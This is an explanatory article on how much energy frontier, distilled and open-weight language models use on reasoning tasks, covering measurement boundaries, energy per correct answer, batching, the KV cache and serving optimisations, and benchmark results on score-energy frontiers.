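# Energy use of frontier and distilled language models on reasoning tasks

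## What counts as the energy of a reasoning task?

A language model draws electricity for as long as it works on a request. It usually works longer on a reasoning task, such as a competition mathematics problem or a bug in a program, than in ordinary conversation, because it writes out intermediate steps before answering. The reported energy depends on the model, the hardware and two choices made by the person estimating it: which equipment to include and what to count as one task. Published figures for a single chatbot answer differ by a factor of about a hundred. In *TokWatt*, a database of 134 energy estimates, Bahi (2026) attributes most of that variation to these two choices.

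The figures are also obtained in different ways. A researcher can *measure* the energy by reading a meter or the chips' sensors while a model runs. A company can *disclose* a figure for its own service, with or without explaining its method. Everyone else has to *calculate* the energy from assumptions about the hardware, its power draw and its speed. Of the 134 estimates in the database, 98 were calculated and 22 were measured directly.

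### Units, tokens and kinds of model

A one-watt device uses one joule of energy every second, or 3,600 joules in an hour. This amount of energy is called a watt-hour (Wh). A 10-watt light bulb uses one watt-hour in six minutes.

Language models read and write text in tokens, each a word or part of one. They handle a request in two phases. In prefill, the chips process the whole input in parallel. In decode, they produce the output one token at a time, reading the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) from memory again at each step. Reasoning tokens are the ones a model generates before its answer. Services often hide them from the user, but the chips still have to produce them, so counting only the visible text undercounts the tokens generated.

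Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and, with suitable hardware, run it and measure its energy use. A proprietary model is available only through its developer's service, and the developer keeps the weights and serving set-up private. Frontier models, the most capable at a given time, are mostly proprietary. In distillation, one model, the student, is trained on the outputs or output probabilities of another, usually larger model, the teacher. Google makes its lighter Gemini Flash models this way, according to *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang et al., 2025).

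### From tokens to watt-hours

One piece of arithmetic ties these quantities together:

$$\text{energy per task} = \text{tokens per task} \times \text{energy per token} \times \text{overhead}$$

This is an identity. Abkin, Yang and colleagues (2026) derive a version of it in *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents* by multiplying and dividing the same totals. "Tokens" means output tokens, including reasoning tokens. Energy per token is the energy of the model's work divided by the number of output tokens, so it includes the energy used to read the prompt. Overhead is the ratio of all the energy one wants to count to the part the per-token figure already covers.

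*Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) measured one model's energy use on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, with the model's thinking mode on and off. With thinking on, the model wrote 10,506 tokens per problem at 29.8 joules each, measured for the whole server, for a total of 313,000 joules, or 87 Wh. With thinking off, it wrote 5,991 tokens per problem and used 49.5 Wh. Energy per token differed by less than 0.4% between the two runs, so nearly all of the extra energy came from the extra tokens.

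Thirty joules per token is high, though. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (Yang and Armour, 2026) reports roughly 3 joules per token for the large open-weight model Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct. That figure counts only the graphics processors (GPUs) and comes from machines kept busy with a constant backlog of requests. A model's energy per token depends on the hardware, the number of requests sharing the chips and the length of the text. Token counts can't substitute for energy measurements either, since two of the models that Yang and Armour tested on the same graphics card wrote nearly the same number of tokens but differed 23-fold in energy use.

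### Energy per correct answer

Failed attempts use electricity too. To charge them to the successes, divide the energy of an average attempt by the share of problems solved:

$$\text{energy per correct answer} = \frac{\text{energy per attempt}}{\text{share solved}}$$

Energy per correct answer is the total energy spent on a set of problems divided by the number solved. It includes the energy of one failed attempt for each correct answer if the model solves half the problems, and three if it solves a quarter.

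In a hypothetical case, Model A uses half as much energy per token as Model B, so it would rank as more efficient in a table that compared only energy per token.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per token, chips alone | 1 joule | 2 joules |
| Tokens per attempt | 12,000 | 4,800 |
| Overhead | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Energy per attempt | 5 Wh | 4 Wh |
| Share solved | 50% | 80% |
| Energy per correct answer | 10 Wh | 5 Wh |

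Model A writes two and a half times as much, which more than offsets its advantage, and it also fails more often. As a result, it uses twice as much energy per correct answer.

Abkin and colleagues found a milder case of this. They compared two versions of the same open-weight model, one with its weights rounded to about 4 bits each and the other to about 8, on a task that required a database query about sales. The 4-bit version used 14% less energy per token, so it could have written up to 16% more tokens without using more energy, but it wrote 59% more. A small saving elsewhere in the run offset part of the increase, leaving the 4-bit version with 29% higher energy use per completed task (processors and graphics card, without cooling). Failures did not contribute to the difference, because both versions succeeded on all ten attempts. Such reversals were uncommon. In each of the three experiments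 that covered the full set of tasks, both versions completed between 21 and 26 tasks often enough for a comparison, and only three tasks per experiment showed a reversal larger than the variation between runs.

Energy per correct answer can make a weak model look better than it is. A very small model that solves only the easiest tenth of a problem set, using almost no energy per attempt, may have the best ratio of all, but it would be useless to somebody with a hard problem. Yang and Armour decline to rank models by such a ratio for roughly this reason, and plot score and energy separately. A report that gives energy per correct answer therefore also has to give the share of problems solved.

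The ratio equals the energy needed to keep trying until the answer is right only if every attempt has the same independent chance of success. On a mixed set of problems, failures are concentrated on the hard ones, where a model may fail every time. A user who can't check the answers also won't know when to stop.

### The measurement boundary

The measurement boundary of an energy figure defines which equipment the figure covers. Bahi records five components that can fall inside this boundary and counts how many of the 132 estimates with an energy value include each one.

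| Component | What it covers | Estimates that count it |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | The GPUs or other AI chips that run the model | 127 |
| Host | Ordinary processors, memory and the rest of the server | 112 |
| Idle machines | Capacity held ready for peaks and breakdowns | 1 in full, 17 in part or roughly |
| Facility overhead | Cooling, power conversion and other building loads | 94, and 11 roughly |
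| Manufacture | Making the hardware, spread over its working life | 0 |

One modelling study supplied 91 of the 134 entries, so these counts partly reflect that study's methods. Even so, hardly anyone outside the companies can count idle machines.

Energy estimates usually account for facility overhead using power usage effectiveness (PUE). ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Data centres key performance indicators* (2026) defines PUE as a data centre's total energy use over twelve continuous months divided by the energy its computing equipment used in the same period. At a PUE of 1.5, overhead adds half a watt-hour to every watt-hour of computing. The Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) reports an average of 1.52 across the sites in its survey and 1.36 when larger sites get more weight, with new and large sites routinely at 1.3 or below. Google's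 fleet runs at 1.09. PUE is therefore a fairly small correction for models in big modern data centres. It also doesn't measure waste inside the computer hall. Idle servers count as computing equipment, so a data centre can have an excellent PUE even if many of its servers are idle.

The host makes a bigger difference to any figure that comes from chip sensors. In the AIME runs above, the GPUs accounted for 58.8% of the server's energy and the ordinary processors for about 23.5%, so a GPU reading has to be multiplied by 1.7 to cover the whole server. Elsworth and colleagues arrive at a multiplier of 1.72 for Google's service, but theirs also covers idle machines and the building. The two multipliers are similar only by coincidence, and applying Google's to a figure for a whole server would count the host twice.

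Life-cycle studies use the term embodied impact for the impact of manufacturing, transporting and disposing of hardware. *BIRDS* (2026) applies the term to language-model serving and contrasts it with operational impact, which comes from running the machines. Embodied impact mostly appears in carbon figures. Elsworth and colleagues, for instance, include it in their carbon dioxide figure per prompt but not in their energy figure. They also exclude the user's device and the external network that carries the prompt, over which Google has no operational control.

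### A prompt, a solved problem, a delegated job

An energy figure needs a denominator, which life-cycle assessment calls the functional unit. Life-cycle assessment adds up a product's environmental effects from manufacture to disposal, and the functional unit is the amount of useful service to which the figure refers. In *Amortizing AI Training Carbon Footprint*, Bashir, Grimaldi and colleagues give an example from transport, where a bus and a car can rank in opposite orders on energy per vehicle-kilometre and energy per passenger-kilometre, even though both figures are correct. They add that the international standard for such studies allows a claim that one product beats another only if both deliver the same function at the same quality.

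A language model's energy use can be measured per token or per larger unit of work. *Unveiling Environmental Impacts of Large Language Model Serving* (2025) uses a single token, provided that the models being compared meet the same requirements for quality and speed. The Green Software Foundation's *Beyond Watts* argues for a larger unit. It gives a hypothetical example of two systems with the same job, one of which gets it right the first time while the other gives an incomplete answer, calls more tools and tries again. The second may look efficient per token, but the user gets one finished job from each.

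Companies tend to publish energy per prompt because they can count prompts, but a prompt may be a simple request, such as one for a recipe. Energy per solved problem includes the failed attempts, and measuring it requires someone to mark the answers. A delegated job, or agentic task, involves many model calls and tool runs, and each call processes the earlier text, which grows as the job proceeds. Bahi's reference values, which cover the server plus facility overhead, are 0.34 Wh for a short chat answer, 4.7 Wh for a reasoning answer and 150 Wh for one job that a user hands to a coding agent. The last two are rough, because nine of the ten estimates behind the reasoning value come from one modelling study, and the agent value rests on one person's usage logs and assumed energy per token. The 4.7 Wh figure is per attempt, since it counts reasoning answers whether or not they are correct.

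### Where training fits

Per-task figures usually leave out training, the one-off computation that sets a model's weights. Answering another question adds nothing to the energy already used for training, so that energy doesn't change with a person's choice between two existing models. Separating training from use also helps assign responsibility. The carbon standard in the Green Software Foundation's *SCI for AI Specification Ratified* has one score for the provider, which covers development and training, and another for the consumer, which covers use, so that each accounts for what it can influence.

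Leaving out training hides its energy use, but dividing the training energy by the number of requests the model will ever serve gives each request a share. Bashir and colleagues do this for carbon, and the same division works for energy. In their example, training a frontier model used about 45,000 megawatt-hours. If the model stays in service for 500 days, each request accounts for 0.036 Wh of training energy at 2.5 billion requests a day, or 9 Wh at 10 million a day. In their carbon calculation, with the narrowest definition of training, training makes up 6% of a request's total carbon at the higher volume and 94% at the lower.

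When training energy is divided by the number of requests a model will serve over its life, both numbers are uncertain. The final training run is only part of a model's development, and it produced 37% of the whole project's emissions for the language model BLOOM, about half for OLMo and 4% for the speech model Moshi. Equal shares per request also assign a one-line reply as much training energy as a 10,000-token proof. Shares per token would assign more of that energy to reasoning tasks, which seems fairer, but the developer would then have to forecast how much text the model will generate as well as how many requests it will get.

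Some per-use figures include a share of the energy used to develop the model. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), a guide from the research group Epoch AI, gives one such figure of about 0.6 Wh for a 100-word message to a free chatbot. It may never be possible to calculate this share for an open-weight model, because thousands of organisations can run their own copies and nobody counts the requests.

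## Why does a long chain of reasoning use so much energy?

Suppose a user sends a 300-token competition problem to a language model. During prefill, the chips use each weight they fetch from memory for all 300 tokens at once, so arithmetic speed limits how fast prefill runs. During decode, the model generates the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. If no other request shares the machine, the chips use each weight they fetch for only one token, and the arithmetic units spend most of their time waiting for memory.

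*Only Accepted Tokens Count* (Ma, Afzal and colleagues, 2026) reports that an H100, a widely used Nvidia data-centre GPU, can perform about 316 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte from memory. A decode step for a single request needs only about 10 operations per byte. Fetching a byte also takes far more energy than performing an operation, roughly 93 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) on a related chip, compared with 0.5 for one 16-bit operation.

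Decode therefore uses most of the energy unless the answer is very short. *Energy Considerations of Large Language Model Inference and Efficiency Optimizations* (Fernandez, Na and colleagues, 2025) found exceptions only in tasks such as classification, where the model may write a single token. *From Prompts to Power* (Caravaca, Cuevas and Cuevas, 2025) measured 155 model architectures and found that output tokens used much more energy than input tokens. A reasoning task usually pairs a short prompt with thousands of output tokens, so nearly all of its energy goes into decode.

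### One request or sixty-four

A simple calculation gives the scale. Take a dense model, meaning one that uses all its weights for every token, with 70 billion weights stored in one byte each. It runs on eight H100s with a combined memory bandwidth of about 26.8 terabytes per second. Eight cards at their 700-watt limit draw 5.6 kW, and the rest of the server brings the total to about 7 kW. If reading the weights takes up all the time, one decode step uses

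$$\frac{70\ \text{GB}}{26{,}800\ \text{GB/s}} \times 7{,}000\ \text{W} \approx 18\ \text{J}$$

When the machine handles a single request, those 18 joules produce one token. If 64 requests share the machine, the chips read the weights once and produce 64 tokens, one for each request, using about 0.3 joules per token. A 10,000-token chain of reasoning therefore uses 51 Wh when run alone and 0.8 Wh when 64 requests share the machine.

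The calculation leaves out the arithmetic, the traffic between the eight chips, prefill, software delays, cooling and idle machines. It also assumes that memory reaches its rated speed, which makes the estimate too low, and that power stays constant, which makes it too high. Ma and colleagues measured 2.28 terabytes per second on their version of the H100, compared with the 3.35 per card assumed here. At that speed, the lone request would use 27 joules per token. But a GPU waiting for memory doesn't draw full power. Their figures for one model serving a single request imply about 380 watts, on a card with a 700-watt limit.

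That model, Gemma 4 31B, is a good check on the example because its 31 billion weights, at two bytes each, take up about 62 GB. On one H100, counting only the GPU's energy, it used 12.7 joules per token with a single request and 0.52 joules with 64 requests at once, a 24-fold saving. For four smaller dense models, the saving was 34-fold to 41-fold. Batching falls well short of the ideal 64-fold saving, but it still matters more than anything else an operator can change. It also delays users of dense models only a little, as going from one request to 32 lengthened the wait between tokens by 9 to 34%.

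A server can only batch the requests it has, and they don't all finish together. With a fixed batch, a slot stays empty from the moment its request ends until the longest one is done. Continuous batching immediately fills the slot with a waiting request. In tests by Fernandez and colleagues, this saved energy when batches were large, but with small batches the scheduling used more energy than it saved. They estimated that good serving software, run with the largest batches that fit in memory, cuts GPU energy by 38 to 73% compared with an unoptimised set-up, depending on the workload. Even then, the GPU used 27 to 64% more energy than one would calculate from its rated speed and power. The median answer in those workloads was at most 41 tokens long, so these percentages may not apply to long chains of reasoning.

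### The cache that grows with the answer

The largest omission from the 18-joule calculation is the KV cache. To produce a token, the model compares it with every earlier token in the text. It would be wasteful to recompute the earlier tokens each time, so the server stores two lists of numbers for each of them, a key and a value, at every layer of the model. The size of the cache per token of text is

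$$2 \times \text{layers} \times \text{key-value heads} \times \text{head dimension} \times \text{bytes per value}$$

The heads are parallel units that make the comparison, and the head dimension is the length of the list each one uses. The 70-billion-parameter Llama models have 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head dimension of 128. At two bytes per value, each token takes up 327,680 bytes, so a 32,000-token trace needs about 10 GB.

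Requests processed together share the model's weights, but each has its own cache. The memory traffic for each new token is therefore the size of the weights divided by the number of requests, plus the full size of that request's cache. Niu, Sencer and colleagues (2026), in *The Token-Energy Law of LLM Decode*, compared this sum with the actual memory reads of three models with roughly 7 to 14 billion parameters, at text lengths from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens. The two differed by less than 0.2% on average.

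Return to the eight H100s, now with 50 requests that have all reached the same length:

| Tokens so far | Share of the weights | Own cache | Energy per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 GB | 0 GB | 0.4 J |
| 8,000 | 1.4 GB | 2.6 GB | 1.1 J |
| 16,000 | 1.4 GB | 5.2 GB | 1.7 J |
| 32,000 | 1.4 GB | 10.5 GB | 3.1 J |

By this calculation, a full 32,000-token trace uses about 15 Wh, while a 320-token reply on the same machine uses 0.03 Wh. The trace is a hundred times as long but uses about 450 times as much energy.

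Long traces also use up memory. The eight cards hold 640 GB in total, and the weights take up 70 GB. The rest has room for about 1,700 conversations of 1,000 tokens but only 54 traces of 32,000 tokens. Long traces therefore reduce the number of requests that can share each read of the weights, and they also add reads of their own.

Measured increases are less steep than the idealised ones, partly because a chip draws power for as long as a step lasts, regardless of what it is reading. When Niu and colleagues predicted the energy per token of a 7-billion-parameter model, their worst error was 35% using memory traffic alone, 29% using time alone and 2% using both.

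*Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest measurement of the combined effect. It compares the energy Qwen 3 32B used for ordinary chat with the energy it used for graduate-level science questions, which the model reasoned through before answering. The model ran on one B200, a GPU one generation newer than the H100, and the measurements include only GPU energy.

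| | Chat | Science questions with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Output tokens per response | 627 | 7,035 |
| Largest batch | 512 | 128 |
| Energy per token, batch of 128 | 0.21 J | 0.31 J |
| Energy per token, largest batch | 0.15 J | 0.31 J |
| Energy per response | 95 J (0.03 Wh) | 2,192 J (0.6 Wh) |

In reasoning mode, the model wrote 11 times as many tokens and used about twice as much energy on each, which together raised its energy use by a factor of 23. Half of the per-token difference remained when both jobs ran at the same batch size. The average factor across all the models tested was similar, at 25. These factors don't isolate the extra energy that reasoning uses on a given problem, because the questions differed as well as the mode. Yang and Armour found that late tokens used two to five times as much energy as early ones.

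When memory limits the batch size, extra chips can save energy. Chung and colleagues found that a single H100 running OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS 120B could serve at most 64 requests at once. Two H100s could serve 2,048, and their minimum energy per token was 68% lower. Otherwise, extra chips mostly increase speed. When Fernandez and colleagues spread an 8-billion-parameter model over four GPUs, it produced answers 61% sooner but used 55% more energy.

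### Ways to change the sum

**Mixture-of-experts models** read fewer weights per token because they divide many of their weights into blocks, called experts, and send each token through only a few. Qwen 3 30B-A3B uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, and Chung and colleagues found that it needed 3.6 times less energy per token than the dense 32-billion-parameter model from the same family. The saving is smaller than the tenfold difference in active parameters because different requests use different experts, so every request added to a batch brings more weights to read. In tests by Ma and colleagues, going from one request to 64 cut the energy per token of four mixture-of-experts models by a factor of 8 to 13, compared with 24 to 41 for dense models. Unused experts also occupy memory. Qwen 3 235B-A22B has fewer active parameters than the dense 32-billion-parameter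 model but used more energy because it has to run on more GPUs. Fernandez and colleagues also found, at a small scale, that a mixture-of-experts model used up to 54% more energy than a dense model with a similar number of active parameters.

**Lower numerical precision** makes each weight smaller. Going from two bytes to one (a format called FP8) halves the weight data read and leaves more room for caches, but the chips then have to convert and rescale numbers. With batches of 8 to 16, FP8 used more energy in all seven comparisons by Chung and colleagues, with a median increase of 30%. With batches of 65 to 256, it used less in 11 of 12, and the median saving was 11%. Yang and Armour found a saving of about a quarter on fully loaded machines.

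**Speculative decoding** lets a model produce more than one token each time it reads its weights. A small draft model (or some other shortcut) guesses several tokens ahead, and the main model checks all the guesses in one pass, keeping those before the first mistake. If it accepts four guesses, a single read of the weights yields five tokens. This works best when the arithmetic units would otherwise be idle, which happens less on a busy server. Fernandez and colleagues found that it reduced energy use by up to 29% at batch sizes of 16 or fewer, but increased it by 26% at a batch size of 128.

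Newer drafting methods do better. Ma and colleagues tested 11 models, and the best method for each cut decode energy by a median of 54% when handling a single request. At a batch size of 64, the best method still saved 15 to 52% on every model that could run at that size. These figures are for the best method on programming prompts. One draft model had 5.9 tokens accepted per check on code but only 2 to 3 in conversation, and at a batch size of 64 it saved 51% on code but wasted energy in conversation. Methods that increase speed can also increase energy use, as two did for a 13-billion-parameter model in *Benchmarking the Energy Savings with Speculative Decoding Strategies* (2026). All the answers in the tests by Ma and colleagues were 512 tokens long. Speculation may keep more of its advantage with long reasoning traces, because the chips then wait on the KV cache even in large batches.

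**Prefix caching** reduces prefill work. If a new request begins with text that the server has recently processed, the server can load the stored keys and values and process only the rest. *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026) gives an example of a three-turn conversation in which the server processes 8 tokens instead of 20. The savings grow quickly with context length. *Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents* (2026) reports single calls to a Qwen3 30B model with up to 32,672 tokens of context. Without caching, the fitted energy curve includes a term that grows with the square of the context length and reaches about 830 joules at the longest context. With caching, energy rose by only 0.0023 joules per token of context, or about 75 joules over the same range. Prefix caching does not help with a new chain of reasoning,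 because the server has not processed those tokens yet.

**Running prefill and decode on separate machines**, called disaggregation, lets an operator tune each machine to its job. *DualScale* (2026) relies on the two phases responding differently to the chip's clock speed. When they share a GPU, one setting has to suit both. *Phase-Decoupled, Model-Calibrated Power Control for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026) describes a shared deployment in which the best power setting for decode improved its efficiency by 28 to 31% but made the longest waits for a first token eleven times as long. A setting that avoided such long waits limited the gain to 18 to 20%.

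In *A Matter of Stages* (2026), separating the stages cut GPU energy per request by 13 to 37% at almost the same throughput, with smaller savings under heavy load. Those models also processed images, which gives the machines ahead of decode much more work than reasoning does. *Reasoning Language Model Inference Serving Unveiled* (2025) paired one prefill device with one decode device for reasoning models. The prefill device sat largely idle while the decode device became the bottleneck, and performance got worse. The experiment didn't measure energy, but an idle GPU still draws power, so the arrangement probably wastes energy unless the operator assigns far more machines to decode than to prefill.

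### Several answers, many calls

A developer can often raise a model's score by having it answer the same question several times and taking the most common answer. The added energy depends on how the answers are produced. In *Sample Count Is Not Enough*, Kashaniyan and Jannesari (2026) measured the GPU energy two small models used when answering school mathematics problems this way. When Phi-3-mini wrote eight answers in one batch, energy per question rose from 631 to 1,286 joules and accuracy from 81% to 90%. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, energy rose from 596 to 975 joules and accuracy from 51% to 70%. Energy per correct answer therefore rose by about 85% for Phi-3-mini and 20% for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

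Generating eight answers together used only about twice as much energy as generating one, because the GPU had no other requests to process and the eight could share each read of the weights. Generating them one after another took 4.6 to 4.9 times as much energy as generating them together. On a server that is already full, the extra answers would take slots from other requests, and eight answers should use closer to eight times the energy of one.

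Sampling several answers can also be a poor use of energy compared with using a bigger model. *Beyond Test-Time Compute Strategies* (Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao, 2025) tested a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions, one request at a time. Voting among up to 16 answers raised the model's energy use by 72 to 177% and improved its accuracy by 0 to 19%. Letting it write out its reasoning in up to 512 tokens, instead of answering directly in one, multiplied its energy use more than a hundredfold. The 8-billion-parameter version, answering directly, was more accurate than the small model with either method and used only 35 to 65% more energy than the small model answering directly.

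Agents also multiply the total number of tokens because each call includes all the earlier text again. If every call adds 2,000 tokens, the fiftieth call includes 100,000 tokens, and the fifty calls total 2.55 million. Doubling the number of calls roughly quadruples the total, a pattern that *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) also describes.

Prefix caching removes most of the repeated prefill, but during decode the model still has to read the whole context to compare each new token with it. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten weeks of one engineer's work with the coding agent Claude Code and found that 94.8% of all tokens were cached context, about 260 for every token the model wrote. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) estimates that in the median request to GitHub's Copilot coding agent, with 68,000 tokens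 of context and 247 of output, cache reads use 13 times as much energy as in a chat request, with or without prefix caching.

How much prefill an agent avoids depends on how it arranges its context. An agent that only adds text to the end can reuse up to 99% of its context, according to *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*. Deep-research tools, which often reorder or refetch material between calls, may reuse 1% or less, so the server must reprocess almost the entire context each time.

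## How much energy do open-weight models use per correct answer?

Anyone with the right hardware can measure how much energy an open-weight model uses. In the largest such study, Yang and Armour measured 86 open-weight checkpoints (saved versions of a model's weights) on seven standard tests. On AIME, the models that got at least 80% of the problems right used between 1.5 and 50 Wh per correct answer. These figures include only the energy used by the GPUs, measured on fully loaded machines.

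### How the measurements work

The checkpoints come from eleven model families, including Qwen, DeepSeek, Llama and Gemma, and date from July 2024 to August 2026. They have between 0.8 billion and 400 billion parameters. Half are dense and half are mixture-of-experts models. Many have a switch that turns thinking on or off, or several levels of reasoning effort. Yang and Armour treated each setting as a separate configuration, for a total of 134 configurations.

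| Test | What it covers | Items | Output limit (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 541 | 8,000 |
| MMLU-Pro (sample) | Knowledge | 1,000 | 16,000 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 198 | 32,000 |
| MATH-500 | Mathematics | 500 | 16,000 |
| AIME 2025 and 2026 | Competition mathematics | 60 | 32,000 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 175 | 32,000 |
| BFCL v3 | Using software tools | 2,073 | 4,000 per turn |

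If a model reaches the output limit before giving an answer, the problem counts as wrong, but the energy still counts.

The six hardware platforms range from a desktop graphics card, the RTX 5090, to a server with eight H100s. For the main comparison, small models ran on the RTX 5090, medium ones on the RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card, and large ones on the H100 server. Yang and Armour kept a constant queue of requests so that batches stayed as large as the serving software allowed, a setup they call saturated serving. They read the power from the GPUs' sensors and discarded the first 10% and last 15% of each run, when the machine was filling up or emptying.

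### From 1.5 to 50 watt-hours

Of the 29 configurations that scored at least 80% on AIME, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at medium reasoning effort used the least energy per correct answer, 1.5 Wh on one RTX PRO 6000. GLM-4.7, from the Chinese company Z.ai, used the most, 50 Wh with thinking on. It ran on the eight H100s, so part of the 33-fold difference comes from the hardware. GLM-4.7 also uses about six times as many active parameters.

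Accuracy explains little of the variation in energy per correct answer. Yang and Armour sorted the configurations into five-point bands of AIME accuracy, from 40% to 90%. Within every band, the least efficient configuration used 12 to 36 times as much energy per correct answer as the most efficient one.

Across all configurations, a correct AIME answer took between 0.54 and 815 Wh. The highest figures come from models that solved almost no problems, and excluding configurations below 5% accuracy lowers the maximum to 50 Wh. Other tests took less energy per correct answer than AIME or about as much. The median configuration used 0.12 Wh per correct answer on IFEval and 5.9 Wh on LiveCodeBench.

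These figures exclude the energy used by the rest of the server. *Where Does the Energy Go?* uses a multiplier of 1.7 to account for it, though that may not hold on different machines. With this multiplier, the strong models would use about 2.5 to 85 Wh per correct answer, excluding cooling.

### The score–energy frontier

Since energy per correct answer can make a weak model look good, Yang and Armour instead look for the Pareto frontier of score and energy. One configuration dominates another if it scores at least as high, uses no more energy, and is strictly better on at least one of the two. The frontier consists of the configurations that no other dominates. Someone might still choose a configuration off the frontier, but only for reasons other than score and energy, such as speed or its licence.

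For example, IBM's Granite-4.2-30b with thinking on scored 77.6 on average over the seven tests and used 1,307 Wh on a typical run through one test. Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B, with thinking off and on the same card, scored 79.5 and used 49 Wh. Gemma dominates Granite, with a better score for about a twenty-seventh of the energy. (The typical run is a geometric mean over the tests, which keeps the longest ones from swamping the rest.)

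That was the widest gap, but most configurations had a better alternative. Only 21 of the 82 configurations in the main comparison were on the frontier for their hardware. The median configuration off the frontier used 2.6 to 4.8 times as much energy as the lowest-energy configuration that scored at least as well, depending on the hardware. Random variation in the scores and energy readings has little effect on these results. When Yang and Armour redrew the frontiers 2,000 times with simulated noise, 18 of the 21 stayed on the frontier in at least 85% of the draws.

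On all three frontiers, the top-scoring model had thinking on. But on each platform, some configuration without thinking scored within five points of the best and used between a sixth and a quarter of the energy. Of the 21 frontier members, 15 had no thinking mode or had it switched off.

Yang and Armour found no detectable trend in energy per point with release date, although scores rose. In 30 comparisons between a model and its predecessor of the same size, the median energy per point was 0.97 times the old figure, which is practically no change. They had few models from before mid-2025, so they could have missed a slower trend.

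The frontier also depends on the choice of tests. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) compared 39 models on German-language work for public administration, such as summarising documents and answering questions about them. It includes estimated energy consumption as a separate criterion, alongside quality and transparency. No model came first on everything, and a model's size was a poor guide to its quality. A public office that used a frontier based on competition mathematics could easily choose a model poorly suited to its work.

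### What thinking adds

Yang and Armour ran 44 configurations on the same problems and hardware with thinking off and then on. Thinking increased energy use by a factor of 3.7 on average. It raised the average score by a median of 4.5 points and a mean of 6.3.

With thinking on, Nvidia's Nemotron models improved by a median of 20.6 points and the GLM models by 12.0, while Alibaba's Qwen models lost a median of 0.7. Eight of the 44 pairs scored lower with thinking on, all of them Qwen models. In general, models that did badly without thinking gained the most from it.

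The effect of thinking on energy per correct answer therefore depends on how often a model succeeds without it. If thinking multiplies energy use by 3.7, energy per correct answer stays the same only if the share of problems solved rises by the same factor, say from 20% to 74%. With the same increase in energy use, a model that goes from 70% to 74.5% uses about 3.5 times as much energy per correct answer. In the measurements, median energy per correct answer was 1.7 to 4.5 times as high for thinking configurations as for the others, depending on the test. This comparison does not help someone whose problem the model never solves without thinking.

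### When the output limit cuts a model off

The output limits caused much of the trouble with the Qwen models. Turning thinking on raised the average share of answers cut off at the limit from 3% to 17%. For the four Qwen configurations that lost the most, the share was between 25% and 62%. These models may well have been on the way to a correct answer when they were cut off.

Yang and Armour calculated an upper bound by assuming that the unfinished answers would have been right as often as the finished ones. The four configurations would then have scored between 78 and 88. This estimate is generous because a model tends to reach its output limit on the problems that are hardest for it, and the calculation leaves out the energy needed to finish those answers.

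They also reran four thinking configurations with limits from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. Raising the limit beyond 32,000 improved scores by 7 to 25 points on AIME 2026 and by 6 to 21 on LiveCodeBench, but used 1.1 to 6.1 times as much energy. Some of the increase in energy came from late tokens, which each used 2.0 to 4.9 times as much as early ones.

The energy used to gain accuracy by raising the output limit varied enormously between models. With the final doubling of the limit, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning used 1 Wh for each additional AIME point and GLM-5.3-Flash used 239 Wh. On LiveCodeBench, the figures were 5 and 1,869 Wh. Raising the limit also changed the models' ranking on AIME, where DeepSeek-V4-Flash came last of the four at 32,000 tokens and first at the highest limit. A figure for energy per correct answer therefore holds only for the output limit at which it was measured. A low limit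 makes a model that produces long outputs look less capable, and less energy-intensive per attempt, than it is.

### Can token counts stand in for energy?

Counting tokens is much easier than measuring energy, and it works for models on someone else's servers if the service reports all the tokens. Token counts would be a convenient substitute if they were accurate enough to rank models by energy use.

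Yang and Armour found that ranking models by token count puts 18 to 24% of pairs in the wrong order for energy use. Ranking by active parameters is worse, since they correlate more weakly with energy, but the errors in the token ranking still affect which models appear efficient. Frontiers based on score and tokens included only 10 of the 25 models on the corresponding score–energy frontiers. They omitted models that generate many tokens but use little energy per token, including the Gemma model that beat Granite above. They also included Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct, which generates relatively few tokens but uses a lot of energy on each.

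Energy per token varies nearly as widely as the number of tokens. Excluding the highest and lowest tenth of values, token counts on a given platform differed by a factor of 6 to 14, and energy per token by a factor of 3 to 10. The two were almost uncorrelated, so the number of tokens a model generates is almost no help in predicting how much energy each one takes.

Token counts accounted for 60 to 85% of the variation in energy (on a logarithmic scale), but much of that comes from the difference between reasoning and non-reasoning models. Within either group, energy per token matters about as much as token count. For one model on one machine, token count is a better guide to energy use, although it doesn't reflect the higher energy use of later tokens.

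### Precision and hardware

One way to save energy after choosing a model is to use weights in the FP8 format. FP8 reduced GPU energy in 27 of 28 matched pairs, by 27% on average across all pairs, while the median score changed by only 0.15 points. The saving ranged from 16% on the RTX 5090 to 31% on the RTX PRO 6000. The machines were fully loaded, which is when FP8 does best.

The choice of hardware also affects energy use. Yang and Armour ran the same medium-sized models on four platforms and found that energy use ranged from about half to 2.2 times that of the RTX PRO 6000. A pair of older RTX A6000 cards used about twice as much energy as the RTX PRO 6000 on every model. But the models' ranking hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.99 between platforms (1 would mean an identical order).

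The GB10, the chip in a small Nvidia desktop computer, used 1.03 times as much energy as the RTX PRO 6000 when its whole chip package was counted. Its GPU reading alone was 0.61 times that of the RTX PRO 6000, which made it look more efficient, but that reading leaves out the GB10's memory, while the RTX PRO 6000's reading includes the card's memory.

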